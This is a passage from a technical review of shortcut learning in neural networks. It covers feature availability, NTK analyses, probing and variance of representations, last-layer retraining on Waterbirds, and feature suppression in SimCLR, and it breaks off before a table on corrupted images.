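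reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ).

The score is +1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. Some reliance on the shortcut can be sensible, because the shortcut carries information that the core feature lacks. The shortcut bias is therefore the model's score minus the score of the statistically optimal classifier.

With predictivities of 0.9 for the core feature z_c and 0.85 for the shortcut z_s, the optimal classifier gives z_c about 2.5 times the weight of z_s. Its accuracy is about 90.7%, barely better than that of the core feature alone. But eight-layer ReLU networks were biased toward the shortcut when its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. One example network that Hermann and colleagues plot had a shortcut bias of 0.53. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks were biased toward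 whichever was more available.

A ratio of 64 is extreme because it gives the shortcut thousands of times the core feature's variance in the input. At this ratio, deeper networks were more biased. With equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, ReLU and tanh networks were more biased than linear networks of the same size. Networks also relied more on a shallowly nested feature than on a deeply nested one with equal amplification.

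Much smaller differences mattered in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on images of a circle and a square at random positions. The shortcut value set the circle's colour, and the core value set the square's. When the colours were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle grew with its area. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the classifier favoured it even though its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may help explain why classifiers use backgrounds.

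### What the kernel theory shows

Hermann and colleagues also analysed the bias mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In a very wide network, each weight barely moves during training, so a simpler method with a fixed kernel can approximate the network. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. They rescale each of the two features slightly in turn, calculate how the learned function changes, and compare the two sensitivities.

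In a two-layer linear network the sensitivities are equal, whatever the amplifications. In a ReLU network, the first difference between them has the same sign as

(α_s μ_s)² − (α_c μ_c)².

The network is thus more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the formula implies greater sensitivity to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The formula gives only the direction of this bias. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so it is tiny for small rescalings. The simulations are better evidence of how strong the bias can be.

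This formula also separates the availability account from feature contamination. Availability can only magnify an existing correlation with the label, because a nuisance that is independent of the label has μ_s = 0 and its product stays at zero however much it is amplified. Contamination needs no correlation, but it needs a background with a nonzero mean, and both features in the data of Hermann and colleagues average zero over the two classes. Neither failure can therefore arise in the data used to study the other. The contamination account predicts damage when the background's values shift, while the availability account predicts damage when the link between shortcut and label breaks.

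The kernel proof depends on strong approximations. It replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic and treats the variation within each class as very small. As that variation approaches zero, both features become perfect predictors, which removes the difference in predictivity studied in the simulations.

### Linear models can prefer shortcuts too

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of small variation "somewhat risky", because real images within a group differ a great deal. They study data made up of clusters, with large clusters for the examples that fit the shortcut and small ones for the exceptions. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length 1, and every cluster has variance σ², a linear model trained on squared error gives the direction of a cluster containing a share π of the data a weight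 of size

π / (σ² + π).

Suppose each class has a large cluster with 45% of all the data and a small one with 5%. When σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the model fits the exceptions nearly as well as the rest. When σ² is 1, the weights fall to 0.31 and 0.05. Weight on any direction adds noise to the output for every example, and a small cluster has too few examples for the reduction in error to offset much noise. A linear model therefore relies mainly on the shortcut once the clusters have realistic spread.

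Lim and colleagues used this result to question a rival explanation. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, pushes a linear model towards the largest possible margin between the classes, and earlier work had identified this as a main cause of shortcut learning. Lim and colleagues show that penalising large outputs counteracts this effect and moves the solution towards the one for squared error. That solution still favours the large clusters, so maximising the margin can't be the only cause.

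High variance can still be one reason a classifier learns an irrelevant feature. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) study the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the training examples with the smallest possible weights. If a feature is five times larger in the input, a weight one-fifth the size has the same effect on the output, and the square of that weight is 25 times smaller. The classifier therefore favours high-variance directions.

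Holstege and colleagues propose whitening as a remedy, which rescales and rotates the data so that every direction has variance 1. They tested it on data with an almost perfect core feature, a spurious feature that was five times larger and matched the label 90% of the time, and many coordinates of pure noise. Ordinary logistic regression relied on the spurious feature and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect on test data without the correlation, as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples. Their theoretical analysis covers a large-sample limit with more noise coordinates than examples. In that limit, these settings give the core feature about 46 times as much influence on the output as the spurious one, whatever the spurious feature's scale.

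These findings limit the claim that linear models are unbiased, but they don't contradict the theorem. Rescaling a feature doesn't change the predictions of a linear model fitted by least squares with plenty of examples and no penalty on its weights, because the weight adjusts to compensate. Scale starts to matter when the training method favors small weights or stops before it has converged. At least one of these conditions usually applies to linear probes, so which of two features a probe relies on may partly depend on their variance in the representation.

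### Simple shortcuts and complicated signals

A network can also learn a shortcut first when the shortcut feature is no larger than the others. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) use inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, so neither is informative alone. The third coordinate usually equals the label. A two-layer ReLU network learns this third coordinate first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so they contribute little to further updates, and the signal in the first two coordinates remains suppressed.

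If the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero fast enough as the number of coordinates grows, accuracy on ordinary examples approaches 100% and accuracy on exceptions approaches 0%. This happens even when the network has enough examples that it would learn the signal if the shortcut were absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions is fixed, the network eventually learns the signal in a separate group of neurons, while keeping the shortcut. Their proof follows a network whose weights change substantially, a case the NTK approximation does not cover. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about early training within the NTK approximation.

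*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses features with adjustable difficulty. Each feature is a string of bits whose value depends on whether the sum of a hidden half of them is odd. Longer strings make the feature less available, and random label flips make it less predictive. The paper compares transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers. The transformers handled unpredictive features better than the MLPs did, but handled long ones worse. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so architecture may not be the only reason for these differences.

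More data often helped models use the more predictive feature. When Paren paired an eight-bit feature of predictivity 0.85 with a second feature of varying length and predictivity, MLPs and transformers both learned to use the better one in every case with at least 80,000 training examples. A harder test combined one perfectly predictive feature with five short features of predictivity 0.6. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted almost all the training data but generally failed to use the perfect feature when it was ten bits or longer. Drawing fresh examples for every batch improved the MLPs but often made the transformers worse, because they could not learn the long feature within the training budget.

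These results make shortcut learning look less inevitable than some general theorems suggest. For instance, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves that if a core feature exists and a model is right only some of the time, there must be a shortcut feature related to the core one. Nearly every imperfect classifier meets that condition, whatever the reason for its errors. Paren's experiments are more informative about when shortcut learning occurs, since they show it disappearing with enough data in one setting and persisting in another.

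### Availability in photographs

Researchers have to infer how available the background of a photograph is, because they don't set its amplification factor. Hermann and colleagues resampled Waterbirds so that the kind of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background predicted it. They trained ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. As the background became more predictive, the gap in accuracy between the two sets grew much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. The same happened with photographs of celebrities, where the model predicted the label "attractive" and the competing feature was smiling.

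The researchers concluded that the background and the smile were more available than the core features. This reasoning alone risks being circular, because it infers that a feature is available from the model's overuse of it. They therefore altered the backgrounds directly by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the scene, converting the scene to greyscale, filtering out fine detail, or adding one of two kinds of noise. Models relied more on the bird when they were trained on images with less background, or with a filtered or noisier background.

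How much the model uses the background depends on how much of the background's variance helps to predict the label, which total pixel variance does not measure. Adding noise increases the variation in the background pixels, but it also makes water harder to distinguish from land, so the model uses the background less. Amplification increases the variation that distinguishes water from land, so the model uses the background more.

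Hermann and colleagues also froze a ResNet-50, a larger classifier already trained on ImageNet, and trained only a new output layer. Some of the same manipulations shifted feature use in this model too. They report that the earlier training helped, perhaps because the model had already learned to ignore some of these changes.

Lim and colleagues propose a more direct measure, which scores labels by how closely they align with the patterns the network's tangent kernel learns fastest. On MNIST digits with a small patch in the corner, the score for the patch rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 by 7. On Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, "shortcut labels" scored higher than the true labels in a pretrained ResNet-18. But the researchers chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the model's test predictions, so they have yet to show that the measure can identify an unknown shortcut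 in advance.

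## Experiments with labelled data: what the representation keeps and what the classifier uses

Researchers have trained ordinary neural networks on labelled data with known signals and nuisances to test how irrelevant features affect them. They measure test accuracy, what a probe can decode from the representation, how much of the representation's variance each feature accounts for, and which feature changes the network's answer. These measurements can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

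### Test accuracy on digits with backgrounds

In 2007, Larochelle and colleagues reported test error on their MNIST variations for shallow models and some of the first deep networks. The shallow models included a support vector machine (SVM), which classifies an image by its similarity to selected training images, and a neural network with one hidden layer. The deep networks learned three hidden layers one at a time without labels, and then training on labels adjusted the whole network. They included a stacked autoassociator, in which each layer learned to reproduce its input, and a deep belief network (DBN), in which each layer learned a probabilistic model of its input.

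| Model | Error on plain digits | Error with random dots | Error with picture backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 3.0% | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 4.7% | 20.0% | 27.4% |
| DBN, one hidden layer | 3.9% | 9.8% | 16.2% |
| Stacked autoassociator, three hidden layers | 3.5% | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| DBN, three hidden layers | 3.1% | 6.7% | 16.3% |

Random dots raised the error of the SVM and the ordinary network more than fourfold, and picture backgrounds raised it even further, perhaps because pictures contain edges that resemble pen strokes. The three-layer DBN made fewer than half as many errors as the SVM on random dots. The DBN with a single hidden layer also did much better than the ordinary network and matched the deeper DBN on picture backgrounds, so depth was not the only reason for the three-layer DBN's advantage.

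A wide hidden layer can encode the digit along with the background, and training with labels can then adjust what it encodes. This may be why learning without labels helped. A linear autoencoder can lose the signal entirely when the nuisance has more variance, but that result applies to a representation too small to encode both.

These error rates are now mostly of historical interest. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, have since brought the error below 5% on both kinds of background.

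An error rate also doesn't show what caused the errors. The ordinary network misclassified 27.4% of the digits on picture backgrounds. Its hidden layer may have encoded too little of the digit's shape (crowding out). Or the hidden layer may have encoded the shape well, but the output layer gave too much weight to background pixels that happened to match the labels in training (neglect of a signal that is present). A probe can help distinguish these two problems.

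### What a probe can read after training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created images in which shape, texture and colour vary independently. Each image shows one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They trained AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50 to name one of these features, so the other two were nuisances. Each training set contained seven values of each feature, and every validation image had a value of at least one nuisance that was not in the training set. For example, a network trained to name colours had to name them on new shapes or textures.

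The researchers then froze each network and trained linear probes to read all three features from its upper layers. They ran the same probes on untrained networks, whose weights were still random. A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Accuracy was lower for shape and lower still for texture, but both were well above the 14% expected from guessing. Random weights preserve some of the information in an image, so reading a feature from a trained network does not prove that training created that feature.

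Training made the target feature easier for a probe to read, unless the probe already read it perfectly. It made the nuisances harder to read than in the untrained network, though the probe still did better than chance. In AlexNet, less of each nuisance remained in the later layers. The same pattern appeared with images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Before training, a probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, where guessing would give about 4%. Training the network to name one letter made the other harder to read.

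Training with labels therefore only partly suppresses irrelevant features. This matters to anyone reusing the representation, because a feature irrelevant to the original task may be the target of the next one.

### When two features predict the label

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. They trained the probes on other images, in which all the features varied independently, so a probe could not infer shape from colour. Colour was much easier to decode than shape when those two features predicted the label, and shape was easier to decode than texture when those two did. The less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it would have been enough to classify every training image.

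This ranking matches the one in untrained networks, where colour was easiest to read and texture hardest. Probing an untrained network is therefore a way to guess, with little compute, which feature it will rely on after training. However, the evidence covers only a few kinds of feature and does not show that networks rely on a feature because it is readable at the start. Its readability and its later use could both result from how simple it is to compute.

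In a further experiment, the target feature predicted the label perfectly and a second feature agreed with it in only some of the images. The second feature was generally no easier to decode than in the untrained network, and often harder. Training suppressed it by roughly the same amount as the agreement increased, until the two features matched with a probability of 0.9, when it became slightly easier to decode than before training. With a perfect predictor available, training suppressed a moderately correlated feature much as it did an independent nuisance.

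The result changed when neither feature predicted the label perfectly. In this experiment, the inputs were 32-bit strings and the network was a five-layer MLP. A linear rule could extract the easy feature from half of the string. The hard feature, in the other half, depended on whether two bits differed, which no linear rule can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

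A probe could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, so other features seem to have crowded it out of the representation. A linear probe might have missed a feature that was present in a more complicated form. The *Supplementary Material for "What shapes feature representations?"* therefore also reports tests of non-linear probes, which had a hidden layer of 64 units and were trained on 2,048 examples, eight times as many as the original network. The non-linear probes did only slightly better. Individual input bits remained readable about 80% of the time, but the combination that mattered did not.

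These networks had only 256 training examples, so the result may reflect scarce data more than a general property of neural networks. In Paren's experiments, larger training sets often led networks to use the more predictive feature.

### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, report a more extreme case. They placed MNIST digits above small CIFAR-10 photographs. In one class, every image combined a zero with a car, and in the other, a one with a truck, so a network could use either half to classify the images. To find out which half it used, they randomly exchanged the digits between test images, leaving the photographs and labels in place. They then exchanged the photographs and left the digits in place.

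The researchers tested four standard image classifiers, including ResNet-50. Exchanging the photographs left the distribution of the networks' outputs essentially unchanged. Exchanging the digits shuffled the outputs between the two classes, so they no longer correlated with the label. The networks relied on the digits alone, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell cars from trucks using only the photographs.

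A classifier can ignore the photographs in this dataset without losing accuracy, since the digit is always enough. Shah and colleagues therefore built a synthetic dataset in which relying on the simple feature lowers accuracy. A linear rule on one coordinate reaches 95% accuracy. Along each of the other coordinates, the classes alternate across seven bands, so a classifier needs six boundaries to separate them but can then reach 100%. Fully connected networks reached about 95% on test data, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the simple coordinate. Trained without the simple coordinate, the same networks reached 100% from the same number of examples. The simple feature had therefore made them less accurate even on data from the training distribution.

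The researchers searched over learning rates and other training settings but found none that made the networks use the complex features in their datasets. They note that this search does not rule out a fix within standard training. Combining several independently trained networks, or training on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not solve the problem either.

Longer training may not help. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also used MNIST–CIFAR composites and found that accuracy on shifted test data did not improve late in training. Its theory suggests that when simple features can perfectly classify the training set, a network can lose even the random sensitivity to other features it had at initialization.

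The exchange test measures only which features the output depends on. The networks may have had no useful representation of the vehicles, or one that the output layer did not use. Distinguishing these cases requires a probe, so Shah and colleagues' result does not establish that the complex feature was never learned, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of this.

### How much variance a feature takes up

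A probe shows whether a feature is readable, but not how much of the representation it takes up. Lampinen and colleagues separated these two properties by training networks to predict several independent features, each through its own output. The networks therefore had to learn every feature, instead of relying on some of them to predict a single label. In their experiment on 32-bit strings, the MLP's easy feature was the value of one bit and its hard feature depended on four others, which left 27 bits as nuisances.

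*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed mainly at neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature for around 5%. The two features were equally important to the task and equally well learned, so neither importance nor accuracy can explain the difference.

The order of learning is part of the explanation. The MLP learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance it took up kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later. This narrowed the gap in variance, but the easy feature still took up more. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, because networks learn it first anyway.

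The rest of the explanation is that a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. To detect whether two bits differ, it can use one unit that responds when at least one bit is on and another that responds when both are. It can also use one unit for each of the two combinations in which only one bit is on. These solutions produce different patterns of activity, and a network may contain parts of several. A regression that uses only the final value of the hard feature misses much of this activity, so the researchers also measured the variance explained by all possible patterns of the four relevant bits. With this broader measure, the gap disappeared and sometimes reversed slightly in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but a large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together.

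Other details of training also affected the shares:

- A feature that was present in 10% of examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%.
- In transformers that reported several features in sequence, the features reported earlier generally took up more variance near the output.
- Features with more possible values tended to take up more variance near the output than features with two.

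The easiest feature to learn does not always take up the most variance, though. The researchers trained image classifiers to identify the colour, texture and shape of an object. In plain convolutional networks, colour took up the most variance. In ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, shape did, even though colour was still the easiest to learn. When each image had three objects and each question had only two possible answers, shape no longer took up the most variance in ResNets. The ranking of features by variance therefore depends on the architecture and the form of the task, and may not carry over from one setting to another.

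### Why a large share need not control the answer

Lampinen and colleagues also changed the representation directly. They calculated the average difference between representations with the easy feature present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could reverse every answer about the easy feature without changing any answer about the hard one. The two features are independent, so the easy one is a nuisance for the hard question. It took up about ten times as much variance as the hard feature, but the answers to the hard question didn't depend on it.

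An output layer can leave part of the representation unused, as in Sevetlidis's construction. The MLP's two outputs depend on at most two directions in the last hidden layer, so variation perpendicular to both does not affect them, however large it is.

The experiment is limited as evidence about nuisances because the network was trained to predict the easy feature with its other output, which encouraged a strong representation of that feature. A background that is irrelevant to every output might take up less variance. But the result still shows that a feature can take up a large share of the variance without controlling a particular answer.

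The hard feature's small share of the variance has consequences. Smaller changes to the representation reversed answers about the hard feature than about the easy one, which suggests that noise could disturb the hard feature more easily. The researchers also trained new classifiers on the MLP's representation to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Variance that did not affect the original answer can therefore affect a later model's answers.

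Common analysis methods have the same bias. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of the representation, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four components. A researcher who plotted the first two components would see two neat clusters and might conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

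Comparisons between networks can mislead in a similar way. Representational similarity analysis, widely used in neuroscience, tests whether two systems represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Lampinen and colleagues found that, by this measure, a network trained on both features closely resembled one trained only on the easy feature. Networks trained only on hard features sometimes resembled each other less than they resembled networks computing easier features from the same inputs.

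The follow-up offers no simple correction. Ignoring variance altogether gives random fluctuations the same status as meaningful signals. Intervening on the representation is more reliable, but researchers usually intervene on features they have already found, often with methods biased towards high variance. The follow-up therefore recommends describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for whatever supports each part of it. This is feasible in a controlled benchmark because the researchers know which features they put in.

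### Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset allows a similar test with photographs. Most training images show the bird on a matching background, so researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds in the usual way. Its average accuracy was 98.1% with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%.

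They then froze the network, discarded its last layer and trained a new one on a few hundred held-out images, with equal numbers from each of the four groups. The new layer is a logistic regression on the 2,048 numbers in the representation, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. To make the result more stable, they repeated the fit on ten balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, although the representation had not changed.

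In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied the same procedure to networks trained with other methods. One was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, and has the advantage of using a group label for every training image.

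| Network before retraining | Source | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary training | Izmailov and colleagues | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | Izmailov and colleagues | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary training without ImageNet weights | Kirichenko and colleagues | 6.9% | 53.9% |

Before retraining, group DRO was more than 20 percentage points ahead of ordinary training, but afterwards it had no advantage. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO improves how the last layer weights the features but does little to improve the features themselves.

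The representation also kept information about the background. A linear classifier trained to predict the background instead of the bird was about 91% accurate even on its worst group. Training on Waterbirds had no consistent effect on how easy the background was to read from the representation. The bird and the background were thus both easy to read, and the output weights determined how much each one affected the answer.

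### Why the network underused the bird

To see how the two features combine, Kirichenko and colleagues ran a trained network on each complete image, on the bird alone and on the background alone. The network's score for the complete image was close to the sum of its scores for the two parts. For example, if a duck adds 2 to the score for "waterbird", water adds 3 and forest subtracts 3, then a duck on water scores 5 and a duck in a forest scores −1. The network classifies the duck in the forest as a landbird, even though the duck itself raised the "waterbird" score.

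Ordinary training tends to make the last layer weight the background heavily, because the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. In a balanced set it matches in only half, so it doesn't help logistic regression predict the bird. Retraining on the balanced set lowers accuracy when backgrounds are informative. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a drop from 98.1% to 94.2% in average accuracy, with groups weighted by their proportions in the training set.

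They also tested the networks on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When they removed all birds on mismatched backgrounds from the training set, so that the background perfectly predicted the type of bird, these figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. The perfect correlation made misleading backgrounds much more damaging without making the birds noticeably harder to recognise.

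Poor worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network learned the shortcut from the benchmark's training set. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on grey but 75.2% for the worst group on the original images, almost as low as the network trained with the correlation. It could not have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds, because it never saw the backgrounds in training. Unfamiliar scenery may have disturbed its representation, as feature contamination would predict, or it may have retained associations from its ImageNet training.

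Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the reverse task of naming the background, which made the bird the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on complete images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone, so the networks relied too much on the bird. Networks can therefore overuse the bird as well as the background in these images, even though the background usually covers more of the picture.

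### How much of the result comes from ImageNet

A classifier could easily identify the bird from the representation in these experiments, largely because the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. A larger network, ConvNeXt Large, reached 94.0% in the same way, and training it on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. It had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. The researchers therefore warn against using Waterbirds as a main test of how well a method learns features.

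Without the ImageNet weights, Kirichenko and colleagues could raise worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9% by retraining the last layer. They attribute this to the training set, which has about 4,800 images, too few to learn good features from scratch. Retraining the last layer can recover only what the representation already contains, and this representation lacked much of the signal needed.

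Retraining the last layer can work without pretraining. On photographs of celebrities, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, it raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% in a network trained from scratch. A network initialised with ImageNet weights reached 88.3% after its last layer was retrained.

Medical images are a harder test. Izmailov and colleagues used chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, where the spurious feature was the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. Retraining the last layer often brought little improvement, and they suggest that the original network may already have weighted its features well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also examined medical data and found that retraining can improve accuracy for the worst group but leaves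 the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Crowding out and neglect can look the same

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran the probe that the experiments on stacked images had lacked. They trained a small ResNet from scratch on three versions of a dataset, all with a zero or a one in the top half of each image. The bottom half determined the label and showed a seven or a nine in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. When the top half matched the label in every training image, accuracy on the worst group of mismatched images was 0% for all three versions.

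The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each frozen representation, using balanced images. For the pairs of digits, it identified the bottom half with 99% accuracy in the worst group, so the network had represented the signal well but not used it. For the vehicles, accuracy was much lower, close to the 61% that the researchers obtained from a network that had not been trained on vehicles.

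As a control, the researchers trained the comparison network only on the zeros and ones, then fitted a new last layer to its representations of the complete images. It reached 92.5% accuracy on the sevens and nines, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. The original network's high accuracy on clothes is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything about clothing, since filters that had only learned to tell zeros from ones did about as well. On the sevens and nines, the original network did clearly better than the control, so it must have learned something about them during training.

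When the top half disagreed with the label in just 1% of the training images, the researchers could read the bottom half almost as accurately as if the network had trained on the bottom half alone, even for the vehicles. The networks in Shah and colleagues' main test on stacked images had no such exceptions in their training images, which helps to explain why their result was so extreme.

Crowding out and neglect can also occur together. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits in which each class always had its own colour. Its worst-group accuracy on test images with random colours was 0%. Retraining the last layer raised this to 77.3%, so most of the failure came from neglect. A network trained on digits whose colours were unrelated to the label reached 94.5%. The gap of 17 percentage points suggests that colour had also crowded out some information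 about shape, which retraining the last layer could not restore.

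## Experiments with unlabelled images: competing features and corrupted inputs

Two sets of experiments on training without labels seem to favour opposite methods. In one, a few irrelevant bits stopped joint-embedding models from learning about the images, while a reconstruction model lost very little. In the other, noise and blur did about twice as much damage to a reconstruction model as to two joint-embedding models. The difference is explained by what the two views of each image had in common.

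### How SimCLR matches views

Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method. It takes a batch of n images and makes two views of each, usually by random cropping and colour changes. For every view, the network has to pick out the other view of the same image from the remaining 2n − 1. If s(i, j) is the similarity between the representations of views i and j, the loss for a matching pair is

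loss = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ over k ≠ i of exp(s(i, k)/τ) ].

The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar candidates. Multiplying by τ separates two terms:

τ × loss = −s(i, j) + τ log Σ over k ≠ i of exp(s(i, k)/τ).

The first term is low when matching views have similar representations, and the second is low when all the representations are well spread out. Encoding a property helps lower both terms if matching views share it and it varies between images. An object's shape can meet both conditions, and so can a pattern that a researcher has added.

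Ordinary photographs already have such properties. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and SimCLR learns much worse representations if the augmentation doesn't change the colours. Chen and colleagues treat this as a case of feature suppression, in which colour suppresses the object's class. To study the effect, they built three datasets in which they could control the competing feature.

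### Three datasets with competing features

In DigitOnImageNet, each ImageNet photograph has one MNIST digit added at nine fixed positions, so that crops are likely to include it. The researchers added the digits before making the views, so both views of a photograph carry the same digit. They varied the number of different digit images in the training set from very few to all 60,000.

If every photograph carries the same digit, the digit doesn't help tell photographs apart, but it becomes more useful as the number of different digits grows. With more digits, a linear probe on SimCLR's representation classified the digit more accurately and the object in the photograph much less accurately. Changing the batch size or the depth of the network's final layers barely affected this trade-off. A ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet labels was about equally accurate however many digits there were.

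MultiDigits places two MNIST digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, using random cropping and resizing, and then trained probes on images with a single digit. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the 20-pixel digit.

| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
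|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network scores about 16.5%, so at the higher temperature the representation had lost almost all information about the small digit. Most of the drop in accuracy came between 50 and 60 pixels. The lower temperature delayed the drop but did not prevent it. The probe's accuracy on the large digit was at least 97% throughout.

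Clutter alone doesn't explain this result. In a related test with digits of equal size, SimCLR's accuracy stayed near 99% with up to eight digits on the canvas and above 96% with sixteen. Size may matter so much partly because a random crop can easily miss a digit 20 pixels wide but will usually include part of one 80 pixels wide. This makes the large digit a more reliable clue for matching two views.

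Chen and colleagues wanted the model to learn both digits, so neither is intended as a nuisance. Their third dataset, RandBit, adds an irrelevant random integer to each image. The integer is written in binary, with one extra input channel for each bit. Each extra channel has the same value at every pixel, which makes the integer very easy to extract. The augmentation changes only the image's original channels, so the two views have identical bits.

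On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, probe accuracy fell rapidly as the researchers added bits. Chen and colleagues found that fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the photograph completely on CIFAR-10. Changing the contrastive loss or batch size, or adding a memory of earlier images, did not prevent this. Smaller values of τ helped slightly but also lowered accuracy when there were no extra bits.

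The researchers repeated the MNIST experiment with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns each image into a short random code and rebuilds the image from it. The added bits had little effect on the VAE's representation, even though the model size and other settings were the same.

### Why so few bits are enough

With a batch of 1,024 images, SimCLR only has to tell each image from 1,023 others. If each image carries five random bits, about 32 of the others will have the same five, so the network must still use the picture to find the right match. With ten bits, an average of about one other image has the same ten. With 15 bits, the average falls to 0.03, and the bits alone identify nearly every match. Learning about the picture can then reduce the loss only slightly.

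A larger batch contains more images with the same integer, which makes the picture useful again, but each additional bit doubles the batch size required. Chen and colleagues tested this by training networks with only the second term of the loss, which spreads representations out. That term stopped improving after a few bits, and the batch size needed to improve it further grew exponentially. They estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, larger than most datasets.

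The VAE differs because it has to reproduce the digit as well as the bits, and the digit can't be predicted from the bits. Copying the bits to every pixel may give them a lot of variance, but ten bits add at most ten directions of variation, so a large enough code can hold them and still describe the digit. An autoencoder with a very short code might well have lost the digit, as the two-coordinate example did in theory.

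### Training on corrupted photographs

Van Assel and colleagues tested deep networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with three of the ImageNet-C corruptions: pixelation, Gaussian noise and zoom blur. They trained a masked autoencoder (MAE) as the reconstruction method, and BYOL and DINO as the joint-embedding methods. BYOL and DINO both train a network to match its output for one view of an image to the output of a slowly updated copy of the network for another view of the same image. Unlike SimCLR, neither explicitly pushes the outputs for different images apart.

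The table shows how much a linear probe's accuracy fell when the severity of the corruption rose from 1 to 5.

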